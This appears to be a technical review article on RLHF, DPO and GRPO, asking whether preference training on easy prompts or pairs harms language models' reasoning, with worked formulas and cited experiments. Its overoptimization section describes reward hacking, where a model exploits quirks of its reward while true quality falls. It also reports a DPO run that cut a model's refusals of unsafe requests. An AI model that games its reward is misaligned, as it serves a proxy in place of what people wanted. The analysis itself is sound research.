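# When Preference Training on Easy Tasks Degrades Model Reasoning

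## Preference training and what counts as an easy task

Preference training is a stage of training that teaches a language model to favour some responses over others. People or other models compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and training then makes answers like it more probable. Developers use this stage to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers helpfully and in a suitable tone.

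Preference data includes some requests that the model already handles well and some pairs in which one answer is good and the other is obviously bad. Researchers disagree about how this easy material affects a model's reasoning, by which they mostly mean its success on problems in mathematics, code and logic. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because they use "easy" and "degrades" to mean different things.

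### From raw text to preferences

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining sets those probabilities by having the model predict the next token across a huge body of text. Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model requests with finished answers, and it learns to reproduce the answers. Preference training usually follows. Many recent models then go through a further round of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program checks the results. These stages use very different amounts of data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3* a fully open family of models pretrained on as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. For the smaller reasoning model in that family, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 2.3 million SFT examples and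 only about 200,000 preference pairs. Training recipes keep changing, and Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook he still revises, that some developers now train several specialist models and merge their skills into one model at the end.

The older form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. After SFT, the model writes pairs of answers and people choose between them. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r(x, y)$ such that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people prefer. The language model then writes new answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. Because the reward model only approximates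 human judgement, developers also penalize the language model, with strength $\beta$, for diverging from its starting version.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the fact that the penalised RLHF problem has an exact solution: the best model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities add to one. Read backwards, this gives every answer's reward in terms of how far its probability has moved from the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from the reward of another to the same prompt. What remains is a loss that needs only the pairs:

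$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_w-\beta\Delta_l)\big]$$

$$\Delta_w=\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x),\qquad \Delta_l=\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response, and $y_l$ is the rejected one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable weights $\theta$, gives to response $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, so $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the changes in the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses since training began. $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ again controls how close training keeps the model to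 the reference.

At the first step the two models are identical, so $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are zero and the loss on every pair is $-\log\sigma(0)\approx 0.69$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the log-probability of the chosen response then rises by 5 while that of the rejected response falls by 15, the difference $\beta\Delta_w-\beta\Delta_l$ is $0.1\times 20 = 2$ and the loss drops to about 0.13. The loss would be the same if the chosen response had fallen by 5 and the rejected one by 25, because it depends only on the gap. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's update is weighted by $\sigma(\beta\Delta_l-\beta\Delta_w)$, which shrinks as the gap widens, here from 0.5 at the start to about 0.12.

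### Reinforcement learning with a checker

A few lines of code can check whether a model's answer to 17 × 24 is 408, so nobody needs to judge the answer subjectively. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) gave the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to training that replaces the reward model with a checking function like this. In the simplest version, a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. For code, the checker can be a set of unit tests.

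A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of $G$ answers to one prompt, and each answer's reward $r_i$ becomes an advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean of the group's $G$ rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. If six of eight answers to 17 × 24 are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Some researchers don't divide by the standard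 deviation because, as Lambert explains, it is small when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, so dividing by it gives those problems extra weight.

*Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) defines RLVR as using a rule or program instead of the learned judgements used in preference-based methods. An experiment in which RLVR on easy problems harms a model is therefore only indirect evidence about preference training, relevant through the mechanisms that the two share.

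*DeepSeekMath* writes the updates of SFT, DPO and GRPO in one form, in which each token's log-probability moves up or down in proportion to a coefficient. The methods differ in where the answers come from, what scores them, and how the score becomes a coefficient. DPO and GRPO both push some answers up and others down inside one shared network, so effects of those pushes, such as one problem's update disturbing the model's answers to another, could occur under either. Effects that depend on fresh sampling carry over less well to DPO, which normally trains on answers collected beforehand. RLHF in its original form samples new answers during training, so in that respect it is closer to RLVR than DPO is. GRPO itself does not require a checker, since a learned reward model supplied the scores in *DeepSeekMath*.

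### What "easy" means

An easy prompt is one that the model in training already answers well. For checkable problems the usual measure is the pass rate, the share of the model's sampled answers that are correct, and a problem with a pass rate close to 1 is saturated. Open-ended requests have no correct answer to count. For these, Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, sampled $N$ answers to each prompt $P_i$, scored them with a reward model and took the mean:

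$$D(P_i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_{ij}$$

Prompts with a low mean count as hard. Ten samples per prompt were enough to produce a stable ranking of the more than 61,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Xiao and colleagues drew 200 prompts from each quarter of the ranking and had GPT-4o rate their difficulty independently. They then sorted GPT-4o's ratings into four equal bins, which matched the ranking's quarters for more than 85% of the prompts. Rankings from two different models correlated at about 0.68, so difficulty depends partly on the prompt and partly on the model.

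Mean reward can be a misleading measure of difficulty because reward models learn from preferences. Rafailov and colleagues prove that preferences determine rewards only up to a constant that can differ between prompts. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves the reward model's predicted choices unchanged but makes that prompt look easier relative to others. The agreement with GPT-4o suggests that real reward models do carry some information about difficulty across prompts, but a low mean may sometimes reflect only how the reward model tends to score a certain kind of request.

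Even when researchers define easy problems by pass rate, the cut-off varies widely. In *POPE*, a study of reinforcement learning on hard mathematics, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) call a problem hard if the model almost never solves it in many attempts, and easy otherwise. The "easy" problems in their mixing experiments had a pass rate of about 30%, and the "easier" ones about 60%. Lambert reports that many developers prepare for RLVR by keeping only the problems that their starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time. Both sets of *POPE* problems fall within that range, so results on them may not hold for saturated problems.

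Other researchers sort preference pairs by difficulty, calling a pair easy when its chosen response is so much better than its rejected one that the two are simple to tell apart. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured a held-out pair's difficulty by the step in DPO training after which the model reliably ranks it correctly. Finding that step requires testing the model after every update, so they also used a measure that needs less computation. They trained a model on half the data and computed the DPO loss on each pair in the other half, with a low loss indicating an easy pair. The two measures ranked pairs very similarly, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.93.

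A task can also count as easy because people find it easy. School arithmetic is easy in this sense, while olympiad problems are not. Teachers' grade levels and human ratings measure this kind of difficulty, but experiments that train models on easy tasks and test them on hard ones show that it does not always match how hard a task is for a model.

Prompt difficulty and pair difficulty can differ, even for the same multiplication. If a model gets 17 × 24 right in 98 of 100 attempts, the prompt is easy for that model. But if the chosen response computes 340 + 68 = 408 and the rejected one writes 340 + 78 = 408, with a wrong middle step and the right total, the pair is hard because the responses differ in only one digit. For a much weaker model that succeeds once in twenty attempts, the prompt is hard. The pair is still easy if the chosen response is the model's one correct solution and the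 rejected response adds 17 and 24 to get 41.

The difficulty of a prompt affects the difficulty of the pair built from it. Xiao and colleagues sample five answers per prompt and pair the best-scoring with the worst-scoring. If the attempts are independent, the stronger model, which is right 98% of the time, gets all five right about 90% of the time ($0.98^5$), so the two answers can differ only in their working or wording. The weaker model, which is wrong 95% of the time, gets all five wrong about 77% of the time ($0.95^5$), so the "chosen" response is also wrong. Selecting easy prompts can therefore mean selecting hard pairs, at least on problems with one right answer, and a finding about one kind of difficulty is poor evidence about the other.

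### What "degrades" means

Claims that training harms reasoning rest on benchmark scores. Four benchmarks come up most often:

- AlpacaEval 2 has a judge model compare answers to 805 varied requests with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' liking for long answers.
- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic.
- MATH consists of problems from high-school mathematics competitions.
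- AIME is an American invitational exam for strong high-school students, with 15 questions per paper and a whole number as each answer.

Only the last three test reasoning, and they soon become too easy for new models. Ettinger and colleagues report that their best model scores 96.2% on MATH, which leaves little room to measure improvement.

In its plainest sense, "degrades" means that the model does worse after training than before. Much of the literature shows something weaker, that one set of training data produced worse results than another. If a model scores 50 at the start, 54 after training on easy data and 58 after training on hard data, the easy data improved the model, but by 4 points less than the hard data did. Easy data can also come out ahead. Xiao and colleagues found that easy prompts worked better than hard ones, though both improved on the starting model. A relative loss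 matters to a developer with a fixed budget, but it is not evidence that training damaged the model.

A subtler kind of loss appears only when the model gets several attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers to a problem is correct. With independent samples and a pass rate of $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

and pass@1 is simply the pass rate. Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the model nearly perfect on problem A while it almost forgets how to solve problem B:

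| | Pass rate on A | Pass rate on B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| After training | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Before training, 16 attempts would almost certainly solve A and would solve B with probability $1-0.9^{16}\approx 0.81$. After training, the probability for B falls to about 0.15. Someone who takes the model's first answer sees a clear gain, but someone who can draw 16 answers and check them is much less likely to solve B. This loss also matters for later training because, as Qu and colleagues point out, a problem on which every sample fails gives GRPO no signal. Real results are often less dramatic. *DeepSeekMath* compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and found that accuracy by majority vote over many samples rose while pass@k did not, so the range of problems the model could solve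 neither widened nor narrowed.

A model can get better at chat and worse at reasoning in the same training run. During the DPO stage of Lambert and colleagues' largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 30.4 to 49.8 while its MATH score fell from 63.4 to 59.9. Its score on GSM8K, another mathematics test, rose slightly, from 93.6 to 94.2. RLVR then raised the MATH score to 67.3. This was one run on a broad mix of preference data that nobody had sorted by difficulty, so it is not evidence against easy tasks in particular. It does show that a chat score cannot stand in for a reasoning score. Comparisons between models show this more clearly. In the results that Ettinger and colleagues collected, Qwen 2.5 32B scores 81.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and 13.4 on the 2025 AIME, while a model of the same size that learned from DeepSeek's R1 scores 26.2 and 56.3.

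## What theory predicts for training on easy preference pairs

The DPO loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $m=\beta\Delta_w-\beta\Delta_l$ is the margin. As the margin grows, the pair's weight in the gradient shrinks, which wastes data but does no damage by itself. Theorists have found several ways DPO's updates can still do harm, but they disagree about whether the danger lies in pairs that are easy to tell apart or in pairs that are nearly identical.

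### How the update fades

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. Because the reference model is frozen, the chain rule then gives the form that Rafailov and colleagues derive:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,(g_w-g_l)$$

Here $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The terms in the bracket push the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ scales both pushes, and it falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.119 at a margin of 2 and 0.0025 at a margin of 6. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

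Every pair starts at a margin of 0, so a pair that sets a correct proof against gibberish at first gets the same weight as a pair of proofs that differ in one sign. An easy pair shows itself only by how fast its weight then falls. A small step of size $\eta$ on one pair raises its margin by about

$$\eta\,\beta^2\,\sigma(-m)\,\lVert g_w-g_l\rVert^2$$

so the margin grows fastest when the two responses pull the model's weights in very different directions. If that last factor stayed constant, the training time needed to reach a margin $m$ would be proportional to $m+e^m-1$. That is 8.4 units of time for a margin of 2 and 408 units for a margin of 6. Pairs also help each other along. If a thousand pairs all favour answers in English over answers in the wrong language, the last of them may have a large margin before the model has trained on it once.

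Suppose that 48 pairs in a batch of 64 have reached a margin of 6 and the other 16 are still at 0. The weights of the 48 add up to 0.12 and those of the 16 add up to 8, so the model learns almost entirely from a quarter of the batch, while the developer pays to process all of it. This wastes part of a fixed budget, but the 48 easy pairs barely change the model, so they can't degrade it much. Any harm must come from training on easy pairs before their weights shrink, or from weights that shrink too slowly.

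### When one answer always wins

RLHF and DPO both rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between the two rewards. A preference probability $p$ therefore implies a reward gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.4 if 80% of people prefer the chosen answer, 4.6 at 99%, and infinite at 100%. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that when the gap is infinite, the best-fitting model gives the rejected answer a probability of exactly zero, no matter how heavily $\beta$ weights the penalty for leaving the reference model.

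With limited data, this prediction of harm applies to nearly every pair, not only to the easy pairs on which everyone agrees. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues note that a true preference of 80% can easily look unanimous in a small sample. Three independent raters would all pick the better answer about half the time ($0.8^3\approx 0.51$), and a pair with a single label always looks unanimous. More labels would bring the target margin down to 1.4 for a pair on which people really split 80 to 20, but they would not help for an easy pair.

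How much this matters in practice depends on how long training lasts. By the formula for training time above, reaching a margin of 12 takes about 400 times as long as reaching a margin of 6, so ordinary training stops far short of an infinite margin. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a partial remedy. They also suggest that RLHF with a separate reward model may suffer less because developers regularize the reward model. This keeps its scores finite even where the labels are unanimous, which limits how far training pushes the language model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this limit.

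Their remedy, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the logistic loss with a squared one that has a finite target for the gap. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so both can still drift far from the reference model if they drift together. The objection matters because an unwanted answer's probability can fall to zero without weakening the model's reasoning, and any damage depends on what else changes at the same time.

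### When the chosen response loses probability too

The margin between the chosen and rejected responses can grow while both become less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call a fall in the chosen response's probability during preference training likelihood displacement. This is harmless if the lost probability moves to a paraphrase of the chosen response, but Razin and colleagues found that it can also move to the opposite answer.

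One experiment used a single prompt, a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with in one token. OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. Across all the models and token pairs tested, the preferred token's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 at its lowest point. Because there was only one prompt and each answer was one token, neither conflicting examples nor long answers can have caused the drop.

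Their explanation is based on the vectors that a model uses to score tokens. Training moves the model's internal state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction removes what they have in common. In an invented example, each vector has one entry for denial and one for emphasis: $(1,0)$ for "No", $(1,1)$ for "Never" and $(-1,-0.5)$ for "Yes". If "No" is chosen over "Never", the direction is $(0,-1)$, which has no denial component. A move of size 2 in that direction leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. If the three tokens started with probabilities of 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08, they end at about 0.80, 0.002 and 0.19. The loss improves, but the probability of "Yes" more than doubles.

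For whole responses, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, work out how much one DPO step changes the probability of the chosen response:

$$\Delta\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\approx\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big)$$

The fading weight multiplies the whole expression, so it can shrink a fall in the chosen response's probability but can't turn it into a rise. The sign of the change depends on the last bracket. The chosen response loses probability when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is larger. If $g_l$ is 1.5 times as long as $g_w$, for example, this happens when the cosine of the angle between them exceeds 0.67.

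Both conditions seem to be common in mathematics. The two solutions to 17 × 24 that contain 340 + 68 = 408 and 340 + 78 = 408 are identical up to the wrong digit, so the upward and downward pushes on those earlier tokens cancel exactly. After that digit, both continue with "= 408". DPO raises that ending in one solution and lowers it in the other, although the model's internal state is much the same in both places. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared three datasets and found the pushes from good and bad responses far more opposed on MATH than on film reviews or chat. On MATH, the gradients from incorrect solutions were also consistently larger than those from correct ones. The paper also points out that in a simpler method than DPO, which weights each solution by its current probability, the damping starts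 only after a wrong solution has lost probability. By then, the tokens it shares with right solutions may have lost probability too. DPO's weight has the same lag, because it falls only once the margin has grown.

This mechanism predicts harm from near-identical pairs, and Razin and colleagues tested that prediction directly. For each pair they computed a similarity score from the model's internal states, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

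$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

where $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the model's internal state vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. They took groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback at five points in the ranking and trained a separate model on each group. The higher the score, the further the chosen responses fell. On the least similar pairs the chosen responses gained probability.

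In *Smaug*, Pal and colleagues (2024) had proposed a simpler explanation, that chosen responses lose probability when the two responses in a pair differ by only a few tokens. When Razin and colleagues sorted the same UltraFeedback data by the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, the chosen responses gained probability in nearly every group. This counts against edit distance as a general guide, but less so for mathematics, because UltraFeedback mostly pairs separately written answers, few of which can be as similar as two solutions that differ by one digit.

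Displacement can also cause serious damage outside toy problems. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more of them. For more than 70% of the prompts, both sampled responses were refusals, so DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the fall. Adding an SFT term that directly raises the probability of the chosen response also prevented it, but increased refusals less than filtering did. Pairs of one refusal and one compliant answer, which are easy to tell apart, tended to have low scores.

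These findings suggest that easy pairs are safe, but not that easy prompts are. The requests that caused trouble were mostly ones the model already handled well, so its sampled responses were similar. A math problem that a model nearly always solves also produces pairs of similar responses. If training on easy tasks harms reasoning through displacement, these pairs are the most likely cause. However, Razin and colleagues measured refusals, and a shift from one correct solution to another could be harmless.

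A clear difference in quality also doesn't guarantee a difference in content. In *ChainPrune*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) build pairs of math solutions in which the rejected one is clearly worse. It is either wrong and longer, or correct but with at least five more steps and 50% more tokens. Both solutions come from the same model and often contain equivalent steps, so a pair can be easy to judge and still risk displacement. Pan and colleagues add an SFT term on the chosen solution and report that their recipe needs it.

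### When the rejected response is already unlikely

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes a mechanism that points to the opposite kind of pair. A model turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add to one. A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of one answer raises the score of every other answer in proportion to its current probability. The answer that was already most likely therefore gains the most, which Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect.

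The table works it out for four possible answers and a single step of size 1 on the scores, with no push up on any answer:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| After pushing down D | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.002 |
| After pushing down A | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

D had almost no probability to begin with, but pushing it down still moves 6 points of probability from B and 3 from C to A. If B is the chosen response, training has to offset that loss before B's probability can rise. By contrast, pushing down the model's most likely answer spreads probability to the alternatives.

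The model is usually very unlikely to write a rejected response that is absurd, off-topic or in the wrong language, so squeezing predicts the most harm from easy pairs of this kind. DPO's fading weight gives limited protection because the margin measures change since the start of training. DPO therefore still starts with the full weight of 0.5 when it pushes down a rejected response that was already very unlikely. Rejected responses sampled from the model itself carry less of this risk, since the model was likely enough to write them.

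Ren and Sutherland trained models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback or a similar dataset to see where the probability goes in real models. Over eight passes through the data, almost every response they tracked became less likely, including the chosen ones. The exception was the text formed by taking the model's most probable token at each position, whose log-probability rose from −113 to −63. This text is what the model already favoured, which isn't necessarily good. As a remedy, they ran SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses before DPO, which made the rejected ones more likely at the start of DPO. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT as judge preferred the resulting model's answers to those of an ordinary DPO model 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. Eight passes is more training than most developers would give, and the judges rated general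 quality, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for harm to reasoning.

Jian and colleagues saw something similar on one multiplication problem. They sampled 500 answers to 11 × 12 from a model with half a billion parameters and trained it on five correct and five incorrect ones, leaving out the model's most probable answer. The correct answers gained probability and the incorrect ones lost it, as intended, but the omitted answer gained probability too. DPO can therefore strengthen a mistake when the model's most probable answer is wrong.

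Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue in *3D-Properties* that the imbalance gets worse as training goes on. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two probabilities and find that, as the rejected probability approaches zero, its gradient grows without limit while the chosen response's gradient vanishes. DPO would then only suppress rejected responses. But the gradient grows without limit partly because they differentiate with respect to probabilities, and a very small probability hardly moves when the model's scores change. With respect to log-probabilities, the two gradients have opposite signs and the same size, $\beta\sigma(-m)$. Their toy model, which has four prompts and ten possible responses, gives better support. They varied the responses' starting probabilities. When chosen and rejected responses both started at 0.12, the best response peaked at a probability of about 0.6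 and little probability shifted to responses outside the data. Starting probabilities of 0.02, which stood for text from another source, made the side effects worse.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025), which studies models that read images as well as text, makes the most direct claim that easy pairs do harm. It accepts that DPO's weight nearly vanishes for extremely easy pairs and attributes the harm to moderately easy ones, where $\sigma(m)$ lies between about 0.8 and 0.99. The weight there is still between 0.2 and 0.01, enough for the effect of many such pairs to add up. The paper's method weakens the push against a rejected response when the model already gives it a low probability, which DPO's own weight does not do. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images, a 72-billion-parameter model scored 70.2 before training, 71.1 after ordinary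 DPO and 74.6 after the paper's method. Ordinary DPO therefore still improved the score slightly, and the paper's method also changes the SFT stage, so some of its larger gain may have come from that change.

Displacement and squeezing have the same symptom but different implications for developers, although theorists often treat them as one thing. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does so, and traces the effect to updates against rejected responses that grow fastest where the loss curves most sharply. A pair with a sensible chosen response and an absurd rejected one is safe by Razin and colleagues' similarity score but dangerous by Ren and Sutherland's analysis. The sorted UltraFeedback groups favour Razin and colleagues' view, since the chosen responses in the most distinct pairs gained probability. Settling the matter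 would require varying similarity and starting probability separately in a full-sized model.

### Overoptimization

Every preference method trains on an imperfect proxy for what people want. Overoptimization happens when, past some point, the proxy score keeps rising while true quality falls. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this turning point using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels, then trained a language model against the smaller models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that the gap in their plots between the trained reward model's score and the held-out gold model's score shows how far the language model is exploiting quirks of its reward.

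They measured the distance that training had moved the model as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

Here $a$ sets how quickly quality rises at first and $b$ how soon it turns down. Another way to use a reward model is to sample $n$ answers and keep the best-scoring one. For that method the curve was $d\,(a-b\,d)$, with its own values of $a$ and $b$. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. With the invented values $a=1$ and $b=0.4$ it runs as follows:

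| Distance $d$ | KL | True quality $R(d)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 12.2 | 149 | 0.00 |

The model would be best at a KL of 20, and continuing training to a KL of 149 would erase the whole gain. Raising $b$ to 0.5 lowers the peak to 1.36 and moves it to a KL of about 7. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size and that larger reward models allowed more improvement.

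DPO can also overoptimize, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports on models trained to summarize with DPO, IPO and a related method, with GPT-4 judging the results. Quality rose and then fell as the models moved further from the starting model, and the same formula fitted the curves. Quality often peaked before the model had finished one pass through the data.

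Difficulty does not appear in these formulas, but it could affect $a$ and $b$, which depend on how well the training signal tracks true quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward hacking as a problem of coverage, because training leads the model to write responses unlike those that people compared, and the reward model or the DPO objective has to extrapolate to them. Suppose every pair contains a good answer and a terrible one. The model soon writes only good answers, but the data contain no comparisons between good answers. A cue that happened to separate good answers from terrible ones, such as length, then continues to influence the model. By this argument, easy pairs would make the peak come earlier. Near-identical pairs cover the distinctions that matter later in training, but people label them less reliably, which would also weaken the signal.

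*PIRA* (2025) surveys two groups of remedies. One keeps the language model close to the preference data, and the other makes the reward model more robust, for instance by averaging several reward models or accounting for their uncertainty. Neither group sorts the data by difficulty.

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, found that a model can get better at ranking responses while its own writing deteriorates. In 17 training runs of Llama-2 on UltraFeedback, the more accurately a model ranked unseen pairs, the less often an outside reward model preferred its answers to those of the untrained model (correlation −0.78). They traced the worst failures to a single shift in the model's internal state, common to chosen and rejected responses. Because the shift lowers both scores by nearly the same amount, it barely changes the loss, and in extreme cases the model ends up repeating one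 token.

Li and colleagues' results show how much the fading weight protects against collapse. They take a margin of 5 as the point where a loss effectively stops training on a pair, since the weight has by then fallen to about 1% of its starting value. Standard DPO adds up log-probabilities over the whole response, so with $\beta=0.1$ and an average of 182 tokens, it reaches that point when the gap is only about 0.3 per token. The loss that caused collapse averages over tokens instead and doesn't reach it until the gap is about 42 per token. Training with standard DPO never caused collapse, and the outside judge preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on 68% of prompts, or 66% after three times as much training. By the same arithmetic, though, the protection weakens as responses get shorter. A ten-token answer needs a gap of 5 per token to reach the stopping point,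 and a one-token answer like those in Razin and colleagues' experiment needs a gap of 50. Easy questions often have short answers, so training may widen their gap per token more than the average suggests. Li and colleagues did not test this.

No study appears to fit overoptimization curves separately for easy and hard preference data. Xiao and colleagues come close by training on prompts of different difficulty, but they mainly compare finished models. Training on easy prompts could give better results than training on hard ones after a short run, but still peak earlier and give worse results after a longer run.

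## What theory predicts for reinforcement learning on easy problems

In reinforcement learning with a checker, as in DPO, the training signal shrinks as the model learns its training data. With GRPO it drops to zero once the model solves a problem in every sample, so that problem produces no update. Researchers who expect easy problems to do harm therefore focus on problems the model solves often but not always, and on how training on them affects its answers to other problems.

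### Why the signal peaks at a pass rate of one half

With rewards of 1 and 0 and a pass rate of $p$, the mean reward is $p$ and the variance is

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

which peaks at 0.25 when $p=0.5$. Variance matters because GRPO learns by comparing answers to the same prompt, and two answers earn different rewards with probability $2p(1-p)$. The gradient gives the same result. If a single score $u$ decides whether the model answers correctly, so that $p=\sigma(u)$, a small rise in $u$ raises $p$ at the rate $p(1-p)$.

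With eight samples per problem, the figures are:

| Pass rate | Reward variance | Chance that all eight are right | Chance that all eight are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.048 | about 0 | 0.66 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.66 | about 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.92 | about 0 |

At a pass rate of 0.95, all eight results are the same in about two groups out of three, so the advantages in those groups are zero. The same is true at a pass rate of 0.05, so very easy and very hard problems waste the same number of samples.

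GRPO's division by the standard deviation restores some of the weight of easy problems. If seven of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the one failure gets an advantage of −2.65 and each success gets +0.38. Without the division, these would be −0.875 and +0.125. Averaged over all possible groups, the absolute advantages on a problem with a success rate of 0.95 sum to about 25% of those on a problem with a success rate of 0.5, compared with 19% without the division.

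Most of the remaining training signal on an easy problem thus comes from occasional large updates that make a rare wrong answer less likely. By Ren and Sutherland's squeezing effect, such an update mainly raises the probability of the model's most likely answer, which is usually correct on an easy problem. The update should help on that problem, so any harm has to appear on other problems.

Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, tried to derive the peak at one half in another way. They asked how far the starting model is from the best model that the penalty $\beta$ allows. For a right-or-wrong reward, the KL divergence between the two is

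$$\log\!\big(1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}\big)-\frac{p}{\beta}$$

They state that this divergence is at least $p(1-p)/2\beta^2$, which is largest at $p=0.5$. That expression is an approximation for large $\beta$, not a lower bound. At $p=0.9$ and $\beta=1$, the true divergence is 0.035, below the claimed bound of 0.045. At $\beta=0.1$, the true divergence peaks near $p=0.1$, because the model has more left to learn on hard problems. The case for a pass rate of one half therefore depends on how much the model can learn from a few samples, not on how much it could eventually gain.

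Their experiment supports training on problems of medium difficulty. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, sampling 16 answers to each problem. At every step they dropped problems whose current pass rate fell outside a chosen range and drew others until the batch was full. The starting model averaged 20.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, and plain GRPO raised this to 26.3%. Dropping only the problems whose 16 answers were all right or all wrong gave 27.3%, and keeping pass rates between 0.3 and 0.7 gave 30.1%. A narrower range did no better and took longer, because the model had to attempt many more problems to fill each batch.

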